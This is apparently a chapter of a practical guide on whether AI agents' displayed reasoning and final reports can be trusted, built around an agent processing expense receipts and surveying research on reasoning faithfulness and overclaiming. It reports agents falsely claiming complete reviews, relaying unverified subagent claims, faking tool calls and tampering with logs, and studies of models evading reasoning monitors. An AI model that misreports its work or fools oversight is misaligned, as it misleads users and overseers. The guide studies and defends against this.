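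Two steps from a geometry problem show how little the wording can reveal, because both read like ordinary double-checking but had different effects. The first suggested there might be an error in the problem's setup, and the probability didn't change. A later one suggested the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led the model to find a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

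In the main tests, which used a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, only about 2% of the steps were consequential. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to find these steps from the text alone. On the main test set, the best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the judges reached about half of that maximum, but with correct solutions they reached only 10% to 20% of it. The researchers didn't test human readers, who might do better but would have the same text to work from.

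The measure finds the points at which the outcome could still have gone another way, so the other 98% of the text may still have been useful. For example, a calculation may need a subtotal, but if the model would almost certainly have computed it anyway, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer.

Du and colleagues also applied it to a hint test. They took 100 stories whose authors readers had strongly judged to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the suggested verdict 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. The cue had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began, so the reasoning steps, including any that mentioned the cue, had little effect on it.

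### When reasoning alternates with actions

An agent's reasoning goes back into its context and influences its next action, whereas a model answering an exam question stops once it has answered. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, point out that an unsupported step can therefore do more damage in an agent, because the agent may store it and build on it. They give the example of an agent that correctly identified the book series *Animorphs* after assuming without evidence that a phrase referred to one of its books, so the correct answer concealed the unsupported step.

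With the receipts, the agent could similarly see one from a hotel chain with the day first, note that "this chain uses day-month order", and apply the rule to thirty receipts from hotels in three countries. The note would be faithful, because it determined how the agent read the dates, but it might be wrong for ten of the receipts.

Because the agent alternates between reasoning and acting, the user can check whether each action fits the reasoning before it. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 runs of three programming agents and labeled how each thought related to the action that followed. Mismatches were rare but more common in failed runs. They made up 1.0% of OpenHands' steps in successful runs and 3.5% in failed ones. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 0% and 4.8%.

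For the third agent, RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs contained at least one mismatch, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs. This comparison exaggerates the difference because failed runs were almost twice as long and so had more steps where a mismatch could occur. The rates per step were 1.4% in failed runs and 0.8% in successful ones. The study also can't show that mismatches cause failure, since a hard task could produce both.

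One RepairAgent run shows how a mismatch between reasoning and action can waste steps. The agent wrote that its fix had succeeded and "all test cases passed", but in the same step it tried to refine the fix and submitted an empty one. One step later, it wrote that the earlier fixes hadn't worked and the bug was still there. The correct fix was available at step 6, but the confusion lasted until step 38. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the rates may not apply to current products. But in any product, a user can look for statements in the reasoning that the agent contradicts a step later.

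However, an action that matches the displayed reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful. The agent might write "I'll file this under client entertainment because the bill is large" and then do so, even if it chose that category because of the manager's note.

### From reasoning to decision to action

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) distinguished whether an agent carries out the decision it states from whether that decision follows from its reasoning. He had language models play poker in a simulator, where a program could calculate a reference move for every decision.

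The agents' moves almost always matched their stated decisions. When Wang asked them to write the decision on a separate labeled line, it differed from the actual move in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a program instead extracted the decision from ordinary sentences, the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, mostly because the program misread the sentences. For example, "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and the program often picked the wrong one in such sentences. A person skimming an agent's reasoning can make the same mistake, which is a reason to ask for decisions on a separate line.

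Decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. Wang asked the agents to write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the price of staying in the hand, as a share of the pot after paying it) and a rule. The rule was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05. In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku restated the rule correctly but chose only to call, saying its hand was marginal.

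This problem varied by model. Such misapplications accounted for 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, but only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. The rest came from bad estimates and close calls. Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications (99.5%) erred toward caution, so they can't have been random arithmetic slips. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions.

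Errors of this kind are among the few that a user can catch by reading the reasoning, because it includes the rule, the numbers and the decision. Suppose the user tells the agent to set aside one of two scans only if the date, vendor and amount all match. If the agent then writes "the dates differ by a day, but these are probably the same purchase" and moves one of them, the user can see that it broke the rule without knowing how the model works. Wang's result also suggests that it may help to tell the agent to apply the rule exactly and list doubtful pairs separately, though a finding from poker may not carry over to receipts.

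### Whether unfaithful reasoning is still worth reading

Barez and colleagues take the stricter view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, first circulated in 2025). According to the summary in *CoreThink* (2025), they argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliably interpreting a model and can mislead users in sensitive fields such as law and healthcare. The experiments described above give this view considerable support. DeepSeek-R1 had an answer to the "New World Order" question before it wrote any reasoning, and the models in the hint tests often wrote plausible reasoning that left out what had changed their answer.

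*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out. If the size of the bill and the manager's note both affected the choice of category, an explanation that mentions only the bill is incomplete, but what it says may be accurate. The hint test would still count it as unfaithful. This is a fair objection to treating the test's rates as rates of false explanation. The omission still matters to the person who signs the expense claim, because an auditor would ask about the note.

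Other researchers defend written reasoning as a source of warnings. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest argument for this. As Du and colleagues summarize it, the paper found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate results, the model has to write them down to use them later, so anyone who reads the text can see them. The contrast between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater* fits this explanation well.

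METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Korbak and colleagues (2025) described monitoring models' reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Part of the concern, Young explains, is that rewarding only the final answer during training does not directly encourage a model to keep its reasoning legible or faithful.

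The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone monitoring an agent for dangerous plans needs the plan to appear somewhere in the text, and one sentence about deleting the user's folder would be enough. Someone asking why the agent put a dinner in a certain category needs to know the actual cause and that nothing else was decisive. Written reasoning can serve the first purpose fairly well and still be inadequate for the second.

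The optimistic view has limits even for monitoring. The title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) states one. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, as quoted by Gizmodo. However, OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

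Most decisions in the receipts job are easy. A current model can read a clear amount or choose a category for a train ticket with little or no written reasoning, so the reasons it displays for these choices deserve the least trust. Finding out why a script produced 247 records instead of 250 takes several steps, each dependent on the last, so the displayed reasoning is more likely to include the steps the model actually used.

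It also makes sense to give more weight to what the reasoning mentions than to what it omits. If the agent writes that it couldn't read a total, or that it is about to look in another folder, the user should act on that, since a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. If the reasoning mentions no doubts or outside influence, that is little evidence that there were none.

### Three lines from the receipts job

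Suppose the agent displays these three lines while it works:

- "I opened all 250 files."
- "These two are duplicates because the totals match."
- "I chose this date format because you prefer it."

The first line is about actions, so the user can check it against the action log. The log should contain a read call for each of the 250 file names. Counting names is more reliable than counting calls, because the agent may have opened some scans twice. If a script opened the files, the log may show only one call, and the user then needs the list of files the script processed. Asking for this list in the original request is easier than reconstructing it later. Even a complete log shows only that the agent opened the files, not that it read the second page of a two-page receipt or got the faded amounts right.

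The second line makes three claims. The user can open the two scans to check whether the totals match. The scans also help show whether the receipts are duplicates, but matching totals aren't enough, since two coffees from the same café can cost the same. The date, time and receipt number are better evidence. Two scans from the same shop with the same receipt number almost certainly show the same purchase, while different times on the same day suggest two purchases.

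The remaining claim, made by the word "because", is that the stated reason led to the action. Whether the user can check this depends on how the agent compared the scans. If a script sorted them, the log contains its code, including the rule that produced the result. The code might show that the script compared only totals, in which case the explanation is accurate but the method is poor. Young describes a proposal by Lyu and colleagues that uses the same principle. Their system translates a question into a program and runs it, so the user can inspect the steps that produce the answer. If the agent instead looked at two images and judged them to be the same, the log shows that it opened both but not why it judged them to be the same.

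A user who cares about the reason can therefore ask the agent to sort the duplicates with a script and save the script with the results. A script can compare dates and amounts, but it can't easily judge whether a dinner was for business. It may also use amounts that the model misread, and the code doesn't show why the model chose that sorting rule.

The user can't confirm the third line's claim that the agent chose the date format because the user prefers it. The spreadsheet shows which format the agent used, and the user knows whether they prefer it. The log may show where the agent could have learned the preference, such as the request or last year's spreadsheet. If neither the log nor the request contains any sign of the preference, and the product doesn't store preferences from earlier conversations, the agent probably guessed. But if the agent opened last year's spreadsheet, the user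 can't tell whether it copied the format from there or would have used the same one anyway, since "Because you prefer it" would be an equally natural explanation in both cases.

For a date format, it hardly matters whether the displayed reasoning reflects what drove the action. The user can put "write dates as 2026-03-04" in the request and check the column at the end. The same approach works for most choices a user can specify in advance.

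It matters more when the suspected influence is something like the manager's note. The user can then run a small hint test on a copy of the folder with ten dinner receipts. The agent categorizes the receipts five times with the note in the folder and five times without it, each time in a new session so that earlier answers can't influence it. If a dinner goes under "client entertainment" every time with the note and never without it, the note almost certainly makes the difference, whatever reasons the agent displays. If the category varies in both sets of runs, five repetitions are too few to tell. This is a lot of work for one dinner, but it may be worth doing before giving the agent a year of expense claims.

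## Whether the final report matches what the agent did

Most of the final report is about actions, which a user can check against the action log, but there is no way to confirm the agent's reasons, such as why it chose a particular date format.

### What counts as an overclaim

An agent overclaims when its final report describes work that its log shows it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) chose this definition in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* because it requires no guess about intent. It also doesn't depend on the quality of the result. The agent that copied amounts from a bank statement got the right total, but it still overclaimed when it said it had read every receipt.

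A report can describe the agent's work accurately and still contain a factual error. For example, the agent may have opened a receipt, as it reported, but misread the amount and given the wrong total. The log won't reveal the misreading, and it can't establish whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. Overclaims, where the agent reports work it didn't do, are the easiest of these problems to prove because the claim and the evidence against it are both in writing.

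An agent can also be badly wrong about its work without contradicting its log. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents to order. Eleven of the resulting agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases their builders could see, but averaged only 9.9 on new cases. A builder that reported its high score would have described its records accurately but misjudged the agent it had built. Wang and colleagues therefore counted only claims of completion that the builder's own records contradicted, and found them in 9 of 61 final reports.

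*MCAIR* (2026) uses a broader term, "agent completion unfaithfulness", for a final report that leads the user to believe the agent met the original requirement when it didn't. The term replaces "upward deception", which implies more about the agent's motives than anyone can observe. A report that honestly admits failure counts as faithful, and so does one that discloses a workaround. By this standard, the agent's report would be faithful if the agent used the bank statement and said so.

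### Five review tasks that the agents could have finished

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to find out how often agents overclaim when nothing prevents them from doing the work. Earlier studies had made tasks impossible by breaking tools or withholding files. In OverclaimBench, an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. Every collection fits in the context window of each proprietary model, and the largest would fill 76% of the smallest of those windows.

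Three tasks involve code: a security audit of 100 files, a review of 100 files that configure a company's servers, and a check of 221 files before a software release. The other two involve documents: vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and turning 519 planning documents from a software team into a brief for the team's next period of work. The prompts were neutral and included a request for the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

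The researchers tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary, and each ran in its maker's own coding tool, such as Claude Code or Codex. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

To determine which files an agent had touched, a program first listed every line of text that appeared in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one of these unique lines appeared in the output of a tool call by the agent or a subagent. Lines in search results counted, but file names alone didn't. This rule is generous. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

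Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete. In another 213 (27.5%), it neither made that claim nor mentioned the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The agent disclosed the gap in the remaining 152 runs.

| Model | Runs with an untouched file | False claim of a complete review | Gap not mentioned | Gap disclosed |
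|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
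| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

The last three columns are shares of the runs with an untouched file. Grok 4.6 made few explicit false claims, but its reports usually didn't mention the untouched file, so they would mislead a reader about as often as most other models' reports.

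In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in a release check and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample".

Reports that omit what the agent didn't do are harder to recognize, because each statement in them can be true. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had read text from only 136 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21. In a report on receipts, "processed", "covered" and "went through" could be just as vague.

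### How far to trust these rates

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, using large collections with nested folders, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. Agents therefore shouldn't be expected to skip files in two thirds of ordinary jobs. The high rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs is harder to explain by the size of the task, because an agent can write "I didn't read the rest" however long the task is. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

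Another objection is that a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, did part of the judging. It received the agent's report and a list of touched and untouched files, and decided whether the report claimed full coverage, omitted the gap or disclosed it. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed in 705 of the 774 cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report explicitly claimed full coverage or just failed to mention the gap, a distinction that doesn't affect the 80.4% figure.

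This shows that the judge was consistent, but a model can make the same mistake eight times. The judge also came from one of the companies whose models it was judging, so the differences between companies call for some caution. The overall finding is safer because a program counted the untouched files, and no judge is needed to establish that an agent that opened one proof didn't read 240.

### What a false claim of completeness can hide

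The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each collection. For example, one record in the planning documents showed that a nightly backup reported success although part of it had been failing for weeks.

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched, didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched, claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
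| Left files untouched, disclosed it | 76.8% |

The agents that made explicit false claims missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. The agents that admitted a gap had an even higher miss rate, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. So an honest report doesn't mean the review was better. But the user can learn from it that someone still has to look at the remaining files, whereas a false claim gives the user a reason to skip them.

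The agents failed to report the defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, compared with 1.8% when they hadn't.

An agent can still misreport a file after reading every line. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. Counting the files a model opened can't expose this kind of claim, because the log would show that it had opened the file. Similarly, a model that has seen thousands of ordinary invoices might report the usual tax rate for an invoice that has an unusual one.

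### Subagents improve the review more than the report

In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the same five tasks under both conditions.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
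| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews with an untouched file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Dividing the work among subagents clearly improved the reviews. But when these reviews were still incomplete, the agent almost never said so. Disclosures fell from 66 to 12.

The two percentages in the last row describe different kinds of reviews, however. The reviews still incomplete with subagents were presumably the harder cases, or ones with only a few untouched files, and Claude Opus 5 had only six. Out of 600 reviews in each condition, the number with a misleading report fell from 276 to 183. A user who lets the agent use subagents is therefore less likely to receive a misleading report, but has even less reason to be reassured when a report mentions no gaps.

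One likely reason for the missing disclosures is that the main agent may repeat a subagent's claim to have read everything when nothing in its own context contradicts that claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In that case, the false statement starts with the subagent, but it still misleads the user who relies on it.

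### False claims in real work

OverclaimBench tests one kind of claim under controlled conditions. Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft, studied reports from real programming sessions. They drew 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, and compared each with the earlier conversation and tool records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more.

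To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, they also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were false or corrected after a user challenged them, and sorted these into four categories. The examples about receipts are invented.

| Category | Share | Example from a session | What it might be with receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong place | "The expense claim is ready", when the spreadsheet lacks the second page of every hotel bill |
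| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent said the number of to-do files had risen from 6 to 14, when there were ten | "I found twelve duplicates", when it found ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others | "The scanner blurred the dates", when the agent never checked why it couldn't read them |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was already in a set of changes that the team had merged an hour before the fix existed | "I corrected this year's totals", after editing last year's spreadsheet |

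The shares total slightly more than 100% because a claim can fit more than one category. They cover only mistakes that a user noticed and the agent acknowledged, so the mix in ordinary reports could be different.

Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one session, the agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a simulated version of the program it was meant for. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, although the test had not involved the real program. The plugin hung on the next attempt.

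Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. The time covers the agent's responses and tool calls, including waits, but not the user's reading or thinking. The figures also leave out claims that nobody challenged, which may cause more trouble in the end. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although the faulty software probably accounts for some of that.

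*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 20,574 sessions. A language model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work, for example by saying that an upload or test had succeeded when it hadn't. These roughly 3,640 episodes occurred in at most about 18% of the sessions.

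Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes fell, however, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. The increase in share was not statistically clear within command-line sessions or editor sessions alone. Command-line sessions had a higher share of misreporting and became more common late in the period, which may explain part of the rise.

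The two studies aren't fully independent confirmations, because both use SWE-chat and Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had already labeled.

Search agents can also treat a question as solved when at least one of its conditions is unverified or violated. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "illusory completion" in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, which tested agents on questions with several conditions, such as finding a musician who meets three requirements. Sometimes the agent simply asserted that a condition held, or overlooked evidence to the contrary. In other cases it repeated the same searches without learning anything new, or stopped before looking into one of the conditions. The answer could still be correct by luck. Illusory completion differs from an overclaim because the agent may never say that it checked everything.

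### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

The published rates run from about 15% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers counted different things and divided by different totals. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tested coding agents that control a robot, Claude Code claimed success on 82.1% of the tasks it failed, but only 26.0% of all its success claims in the same runs were false. For every 100 attempts, roughly 30 failed, and the agent claimed success in 95, including 25 of the failures. Those 25 are about 82% of the failures and 26% of the success claims.

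A developer who wants to know how an agent behaves after failing needs the first number, while a user who has just been told "Done" needs the second.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports about coverage | Runs with an untouched file | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same reports | All runs | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | 37.2% |
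| RUIBench, Claude Code | False claims of success | All claims of success | 26.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of misreporting | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claims of completion that the records contradict | Final reports | 14.8% |

On OverclaimBench's tasks, more than half of the agents' claims to have done a complete review were false. The benchmark doesn't report this share directly, but its results set a lower limit. The agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and actually touched every file in 366, so false claims would outnumber true ones even if the agents claimed a complete review in all 366.

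The 37.2% from Yang and colleagues is probably the best single figure for everyday programming, because it comes from a random sample of sessions and covers every kind of claim. But they caution against treating it as an estimate for the whole collection. They may have missed some claims, and the developers were early adopters who had agreed to make their sessions public. The figure also gives the same weight to a report with one wrong number as to a report in which most of the work is made up.

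### Agents that report their own failures

The agents disclosed their gaps in about a fifth of the incomplete OverclaimBench runs, so they are clearly able to report accurately. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line, and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The agent that deleted William Baude's lecture notes also admitted doing so.

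Tang and colleagues report that agents corrected themselves in only 2.99% of the episodes with a visible resolution, while 91.49% were resolved after the developer objected. The 2.99% understates how often agents correct themselves, because the data include only episodes in which a developer pushed back, which leaves out most cases where the agent admitted its mistake first. It also covers all kinds of mistakes, not just false reports.

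An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. Wang and colleagues found contradictions in nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and in none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Their sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little incentive to invent a failure. If an agent reports that it couldn't read three receipts, the user should check those three.

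### Why agents make false claims

Smyth and colleagues think training is the most likely source of mismatches between an agent's report and its actions. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer has it attempt many tasks, and a grader scores the results. The model then becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high score. If a grader scores a confident report of unfinished work above an honest one, training will make confident reports like it more likely.

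This can easily happen when the grader sees the final answer but not the work behind it. A grader that sees only the claim "I reviewed all 519 documents" can't check it, and an admission that 400 documents remain unread looks like a worse result. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human ratings made models better at convincing people without a matching improvement in their answers. OpenAI has also attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. These findings make the explanation plausible, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether this pressure caused the overclaims in their benchmark. Tang and colleagues also offer this pressure only as a possible explanation for the growing share of misreporting.

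Letting the grader read the log would catch an agent that opened one proof out of 240, but it could also give agents an incentive to falsify the log. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. That was a hacking test, which is very different from sorting receipts, but it means that a log is trustworthy only if the agent can't alter it.

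An agent might also learn to make false reports even if the grader made no mistakes. If every training task was short enough that the model always did the work it reported, "finish the work and report it" and "report that the work is finished" would have earned the same scores, so training couldn't favor the first. The difference would appear only when a user assigned a job so long that claiming to have finished was much easier than finishing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Both this explanation and the one based on flawed graders fit METR's observation that agents cheat most on the hardest tasks. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train similar models with different graders and task lengths, then compare their reports.

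Poor record-keeping during the job is another possible cause, and researchers have tested it more directly. When Ko and colleagues gave search agents a running list of which conditions the evidence supported, the number of insufficiently verified answers fell by up to 26.5%. So agents sometimes give a false impression of completeness because they lose track of what they have checked. But better information doesn't solve the whole problem. In one *RUIBench* experiment, the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of success fell only from 87.5% to 81.2% when the software reported to the agent which actions had failed.

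*Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, found that some agents reported success when they had made no progress. An agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may report success as its default way of ending a task. The test couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and an agent's behavior alone often isn't enough to show which is right.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were released after that work, but 48.4% of their reports on incomplete runs still claimed a complete review, and 93.6% were misleading. Their reports disclosed that the review was incomplete in 14 of 219 cases, compared with 51 of 189 for the three Claude models.

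This doesn't prove that the training failed, because nobody has published the rate for the same models without it, and that rate could have been higher. The training also dealt with a different situation. A model that learns to report that a task can't be done when a file is missing hasn't necessarily learned to report that it stopped after 106 documents when it could have read the rest.

### What this means for office files

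Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, but two of the five OverclaimBench tasks were document work. Gemini 3.1 Pro did only these two, so its results reflect document work alone. It left some files unopened in all 40 runs, claimed a complete review in 22 and disclosed the gap in six. The other models also overclaimed on these tasks. Grok 4.6, for example, opened 106 of the 519 planning documents and reported that it had read them all. Overclaiming evidently isn't limited to code, but two tasks are too few to estimate how common it is in office work. The documents were also text files about software and mathematics, not scanned receipts or letters.

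*BABA-Bench* (2026) adds some evidence from outside programming, using agents that acted on behalf of patients in cases that required many steps. Two reviewers labeled each agent's closing summary and found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete. In 233 of these (32%), the agent hadn't achieved all the required outcomes. These may not all be overclaims in the strict sense, because the agent may not have known what was missing. Most of the incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent stopped early, not because it ran out of permitted actions.

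*StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet and reported that it was finished after entering eight. *DevicesWorld* (2026) tested agents that work across several devices and found that they often checked only that a file existed or a command had succeeded, without looking at the contents. In some runs, the agent completed the main spreadsheet but never sent the message the task also required.

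An overclaim is easier to notice in some kinds of results than in others. The receipts job produces one row per purchase, so skipped scans tend to show up as missing rows. Skipped items are harder to notice with a request such as "read through these 250 letters and tell me if anything needs a reply". A list of four letters looks the same whether the agent read all 250 or only 60, and the unread letters may include one with a deadline next week.

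Asking the agent to state its scope doesn't solve this, since the OverclaimBench prompts did that. Asking for a table of each letter's sender, date and main request may help. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces overclaiming, and an agent could invent entries for letters it hadn't opened. But the user could disprove any invented entry by opening that letter.

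## Checking the finished files by hand

Opening every scan to check the agent's work would use up a good part of the time the agent saved, so it makes more sense to start with quick checks that cover every file at once and open individual scans afterwards. The agent's closing message is a poor guide to how much checking a job needs. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps, agents that explicitly signal when they are finished falsely claimed completion in 75.8% of their failures, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). False claims were more common on easier tasks, so even a simple job needs a check.

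The checks for the receipts could run in this order. The times are rough estimates, based on 20 seconds to compare one row with one scan.

| Check | Time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Count the files and the rows | 2 minutes | Lost scans, skipped receipts |
| Compare file fingerprints | 5 minutes | Overwritten or altered scans |
| Open the ten pairs of duplicates | 5 minutes | Genuine purchases that the agent set aside |
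| Compare the total with a card statement | 10 minutes | Wrong or missing amounts |
| Sort each column and look at both ends | 5 minutes | Misplaced decimal points, impossible dates |
| Trace 52 rows back to their scans | 17 minutes | Errors that affect many rows |
| Trace 30 scans forward to their rows | 10 minutes | Purchases missing from the spreadsheet |

### Counts and fingerprints

The scans in the main folder and Duplicates should add up to 250 (here, 240 plus 10), and the spreadsheet should have one row for each of the 240 scans in the main folder. These counts can't show whether a scan in Duplicates is really a separate purchase, so the user should also open each one next to the scan it appears to duplicate. There are only 10, so there's no reason to check just some of them.

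A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code. Renaming or moving a file leaves its code unchanged, so comparing the codes from before and after the job shows whether any content disappeared or changed.

Windows can calculate these codes with the command Get-FileHash in PowerShell, and macOS with shasum in Terminal. The user makes one list before the job and one afterwards, pastes the codes into two columns of a spreadsheet, and sorts each column separately. If no scan was lost or altered, the columns are identical. If a code is missing from the second column, the user can find the lost scan's original name in the first list and restore it from the backup. Someone who forgot to make the first list can still make it from the backup drive.

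Fingerprints can also reveal a loss that leaves the number of files unchanged. If a faulty script copies one scan over another, the folder still contains 250 files, but one fingerprint appears twice and another is missing.

A changed code doesn't prove that a scan is damaged. If the agent rotated the pages or added searchable text to the PDFs, all 250 codes could change while every receipt stayed readable. It's simplest to tell the agent in advance not to change the contents of the scans, because then any changed code needs an explanation. The codes also can't show whether a new file name matches the receipt or whether the spreadsheet is correct.

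### The total and the card statement

The next check compares the spreadsheet with something the agent didn't produce. If the user paid for everything with one card, the business charges on the statement should add up to the spreadsheet's total.

When the totals don't match, the size of the difference is often a clue. If the spreadsheet total is 36.40 too low and the statement contains a charge of 36.40, the agent probably missed that purchase. If the difference in cents is divisible by nine, the agent may have swapped two neighboring digits. For example, entering 54.10 as 45.10 makes the total 9.00 too low. The difference can also have a harmless cause, such as cash purchases, tips added by hand, refunds or currency conversion.

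A matching total is good evidence that the amounts are right, but two errors can cancel out, and the total doesn't depend on the dates or categories. Many banks let customers download a statement as a spreadsheet. The user can then sort both lists by amount and compare them line by line. This checks the amount of every card purchase and takes little longer than checking the total.

The statement is only useful for this if the agent never had access to it and so couldn't have copied amounts from it.

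A mismatch also gives the agent something specific to work on. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) surveyed earlier research and concluded that models correct themselves well when they have reliable outside feedback. It found no earlier work in which models did so on general tasks using only their own feedback. "Your total is 36.40 below my card statement, so find the difference" is therefore a better request than "are you sure?"

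### Why "are you sure?" is a weak check

The question costs nothing, and sometimes it works. The trouble is that a reassuring answer means very little.

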